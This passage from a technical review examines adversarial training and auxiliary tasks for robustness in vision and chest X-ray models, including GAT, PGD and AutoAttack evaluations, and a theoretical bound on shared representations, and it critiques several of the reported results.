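| Autoencoder | 43.65 | 17.36 |
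| Depth and autoencoder | 43.26 | 19.16 |

Adversarial training raised the single-task model's score under attack from 5.04 to 17.05, but lowered its score on clean images by 6.6 points. Adding depth as an auxiliary task raised the score under attack by another 2.40 points. The auxiliary tasks also recovered between 1.3 and 1.7 of the points lost on clean images.

Which auxiliary task helped more depended on the kind of training. When the models trained on clean images, the autoencoder added 1.20 points under the Houdini attack and depth added 0.10. With adversarial training, the autoencoder added 0.31 and depth 2.40. A developer therefore cannot assume that an auxiliary task chosen for ordinary training will also suit adversarial training.

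With depth as the main task, adding segmentation lowered the error under PGD from 2.85 to 2.61, or 8.4%. The error on clean images also fell by 7.6%, so most of this gain may reflect a better depth model.

The multi-task models also made twice as many updates as the single-task model over the same 200 epochs. For each batch, the single-task model trained on one set of adversarial images, made by attacking the main task. The multi-task models trained on that set and a second one, made by attacking the weighted sum of the losses. The second attack may have been much like the first, because the auxiliary weight was so small. Training the single-task model on two attacks per batch, from different random starting points, would show how much of the 2.40 points came from the extra updates.

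### Training against attacks on every task

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained five versions of their fully shared NYUv2 model, each against a different attack. The table shows the average percentage by which segmentation, depth and surface normals got worse under two test attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Damage from an attack on depth | Damage from the balanced attack |
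|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 | 88.5 |
| Surface normals only | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Depth only | 14.1 | 20.3 |
| Segmentation only | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Unweighted sum of losses | 13.2 | 16.6 |
| Balanced across tasks | 12.8 | 16.6 |

Training against all the tasks at once gave the best protection overall. Balancing the tasks made almost no difference, even though the balanced attack is usually stronger. Training against attacks on surface normals worked worst, giving less protection than the other four versions even against those same attacks.

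These results show that adversarial training works on multi-task models, but not that the extra tasks help, because the comparison includes no adversarially trained single-task model. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how the adversarially trained models perform on clean inputs, and worse clean performance would make the relative damage look smaller. The test attacks, like those used in training, were versions of PGD, although Auto-PGD had done more damage to the undefended model.

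### Guided adversarial training

*GAT* describes a more elaborate method, guided adversarial training, for protecting one main task. It has six steps.

1. Attach a head for each auxiliary task to the network's second-to-last layer, so that the tasks share nearly all of the network.
2. If the auxiliary task is self-supervised, transform the images and use the transformation as the label.
3. Run ten-step PGD against the main task's loss.
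4. Compute every task's loss on the clean and perturbed images, and add a penalty that depends on the tasks' gradients.
5. Use MGDA to weight all these terms, then update the network.
6. Remove the auxiliary heads after training.

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10. The self-supervised tasks were rotation prediction and jigsaw, in which the model predicted how an image's 16 pieces had been shuffled. A third task, called macro, used human knowledge to sort the ten classes into vehicles and animals. For chest X-rays, the auxiliary tasks included predicting a second disease or the patient's age or gender.

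The penalty for two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂ at an angle φ is

(1 − cos²φ) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

The paper uses this quantity as a stand-in for the curvature of the loss. For gradients of equal length, it simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which partly cancel, give a value of 2.5.

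Among adversarially trained models, robust accuracy had a correlation of −0.86 with this quantity. This is hard to reconcile with its correlation of −0.87 with the cosine, because for gradients of equal length a higher cosine means a lower penalty. Both correlations could be negative if the gradients pointed away from each other and differed greatly in length. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that reducing the penalty will make a model robust.

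For the macro task, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 44.34% to 48.38% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.47% to 73.70%. The version without the penalty did better on both measures than the single-task model, which scored 39.09% under PGD and 74.49% on clean images.

### Weights, targets and numbers of tasks

The table compares MGDA with equal weights, PCGrad and two other balancing methods. It gives percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 in the 2023 tests.

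| Weighting method | Macro | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 32.16 | 25.43 | 20.25 |
| PCGrad | 44.74 | 41.59 | 33.80 |
| Gradient Vaccine | 35.56 | 40.17 | 36.24 |
| IMTL | 48.21 | 39.93 | 33.84 |
| MGDA | 48.38 | 36.13 | 32.95 |

Only six of the 15 models beat the single-task score of 39.09%. All four balancing methods did better than equal weights on every task, but MGDA was the best of the four only for macro, where it led IMTL by 0.17 points, and the worst for rotation and jigsaw. When the models trained without adversarial examples, no method reached 5% with any of these tasks, so balancing gradients could not replace adversarial training.

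Rotation and jigsaw also lowered clean accuracy, to 56.51% and 43.99% with MGDA. The published procedure also trains the main task on the rotated or shuffled images, which may explain the drop.

Including the auxiliary task in the training attack made the main task less robust. Main-task accuracy under PGD fell from 48.38% to 36.50% with macro as the auxiliary task, and by more than 11 points with rotation or jigsaw. By contrast, training against all tasks worked best on NYUv2, but that experiment measured average damage across all tasks. When the training attack targeted only the auxiliary task, accuracy on the ten-class task was 41.98% with macro and 1.64% with jigsaw.

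The 56.21% in the paper's abstract is the best result from eight combinations of tasks, and comes from a model trained with both rotation and macro. The paper gives no clean accuracy for that model. Adding jigsaw lowered the score to 28.24%, and jigsaw with macro alone gave 16.13%. Depth estimation was the most useful auxiliary task for segmentation in the 2020 adversarial training experiment, but the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with it had 0.5% accuracy under attack.

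### How the gains hold up under AutoAttack

*GAT* does not report an AutoAttack result for the 56.21% model. For models with at most one auxiliary task, AutoAttack results are less favourable than PGD results. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

| Network and auxiliary task | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 39.09 | 27.01 |
| ResNet-50, macro | 48.38 | 32.54 |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 36.13 | 13.82 |
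| ResNet-50, jigsaw | 32.95 | 29.63 |
| WideResNet-28-10, none | 42.52 | 36.29 |
| WideResNet-28-10, macro | 46.60 | 34.44 |

On ResNet-50, the gain from macro shrank from 9.3 points to 5.5. On the larger WideResNet, a gain of 4.1 points became a loss of 1.9. The rotation model was only three points behind the single-task model under PGD but had about half its accuracy under AutoAttack.

The AutoAttack figures also have problems. The jigsaw model scored 23.00% under Auto-PGD but 29.63% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD and counts an image as correct only if every attack on it fails, so its score should not be higher on the same images. For every auxiliary task, the paper also lists the same AutoAttack result for WideResNet-28-10 as for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, which looks like a copying error.

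The paper calls these tests adaptive, but AutoAttack is a fixed package not designed for this defence. A simple adaptive attack could start from images that fool a single-task model. In tests on models trained without adversarial examples, images crafted on a single-task model fooled the rotation model 84.55% of the time, while images crafted on the rotation model fooled the single-task model only 37.95% of the time. The paper concludes that both kinds of model have the same weak areas, but that these are harder for gradient attacks to find in the multi-task model. That would be gradient masking, although a direct attack still fooled the rotation model 98.05% of the time.

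RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so the 56.21% cannot be ranked there. The macro model's 32.54% is far below the leaderboard results cited in the paper's introduction, 51.56% for a ResNet-50 and 66% for a WideResNet-70-16. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report 44.37% for ordinary adversarial training, with no auxiliary task, on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The 2023 method therefore improved on a weak baseline.

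Its comparison with rival methods is also unreliable. For two of them, TRADES and Fast adversarial training, the listed scores match those in another table to two decimal places, but that table reports the methods with the macro task added. Readers therefore cannot tell how well either method did without that task.

The conference abstract of *GAT* also reports that, with limited data, robust accuracy rose from 11% to 42%. These numbers match a test that used a tenth of the training images and an attack of only four PGD steps, where the single-task model scored 11.81% and the macro model 42.68%. With ten steps, the scores were 8.37% and 22.42%. Under AutoAttack, the scores listed for models trained on a tenth of the data were 14.27% and 15.00%, a gain of less than one point.

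### Chest X-rays

The medical result is also an AUC, which here measures how often the model scores a patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing gives 50%. On the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset, the single-task model for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) had an AUC of 50% under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. Adding gender prediction as a second task raised the AUC under the same attack to 83%.

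Even without an attack, the single-task model had an AUC of only 58.76%, compared with 83.35% for the model that also predicted gender. Most of the improvement could therefore come from learning to diagnose the disease at all. For edema (fluid in the lungs), however, predicting gender lowered AUC under attack from 55.69% to 31.46%.

Across three diseases, 12 of the 18 auxiliary tasks raised AUC under attack. But seven of the 21 models, including single-task ones, had a higher AUC under attack than on clean images, so PGD was probably too weak against some of them.

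### Training for clean and adversarial images separately

Wang and colleagues deal with the conflict between clean and adversarial losses by training a separate copy of the network on each loss, rather than on their sum, and combining the copies' parameters.

1. Train one copy on clean images and the other on adversarial images, each with its own learning rate.
2. After each step, take a weighted average of the two copies' parameters and use it to update a running average. The old running average keeps 99.9% of the weight.
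3. After a warm-up of 75 epochs, periodically replace both copies with the running average so that they do not drift too far apart.
4. Keep only the running average as the final model, which is the same size as an ordinary network.

Training the copy on clean images requires no attack, so it adds only about one gradient computation to the 11 needed for ten-step adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

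| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Both losses in one network | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 44.4 | 87.3 / 40.1 | 89.1 / 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3 / 46.1 | 89.3 / 44.8 | 91.0 / 52.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.1 / 23.9 | 60.9 / 19.2 | 63.0 / 24.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.7 / 25.6 | 63.8 / 23.0 | 66.7 / 26.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0 / 35.0 | – | 65.5 / 35.9 |

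Adding the two losses in one network raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness in all four CIFAR tests. Using separate copies of the network improved both, though the gain in robustness over ordinary adversarial training ranged from 0.1 to 6.8 points. The method's strength is that it combines clean accuracy with robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, one competing method reached 48.3% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was only 82.0%.

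Part of the gain may come from the running average, since averaging a network's parameters over many steps can improve it even without a second copy. Applying the same average to the network trained on both losses would test this.

Combining parameters leaves some of the competition in place. When Wang and colleagues added a third copy trained against L2 attacks, the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.1% to 63.4% under L2 AutoAttack but fell from 46.1% to 43.2% under L-infinity AutoAttack, below that of ordinary adversarial training. They prove that improving the training of each copy lowers an upper bound on the combined model's error, but the proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have. They did not try the method with auxiliary tasks such as depth or rotation.

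### What theory guarantees about shared representations

*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024) considers a different use of multiple tasks. A developer adversarially trains an encoder on labelled data from several source tasks, then needs a robust model for a new target task with few labelled examples.

The paper bounds the excess adversarial risk on the target task, which is the gap between the learned model's expected loss under attack and the lowest such loss that any model of the same form could achieve. The bounds show how quickly this gap shrinks as the amount of data grows. They support learning the encoder from diverse source tasks when target-task data is scarce.

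The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- One shared representation must suit all the source tasks and the target task, with only a simple linear predictor on top for each.
- The source tasks must be diverse. If they all rely on the same feature, they reveal little about other features that the target task may need.
- The loss must either be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the prediction can change it only by a proportionate amount, or be non-negative and smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually.

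A model with a small excess risk is not necessarily robust. If the best model of this form fails on 60% of attacked inputs, a learned model with nearly the same risk will fail about as often. The result also concerns learning a new task from earlier ones, so it does not imply that adding depth prediction to a segmentation model, or an accent head to a speech recogniser, will protect the main task.

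Mousavi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the theorem's setting, because they trained simple classifiers for new tasks on top of adversarially trained speech encoders. But they did not use labelled source tasks to make the encoders robust, so their results do not test the theorem's claim about task diversity.
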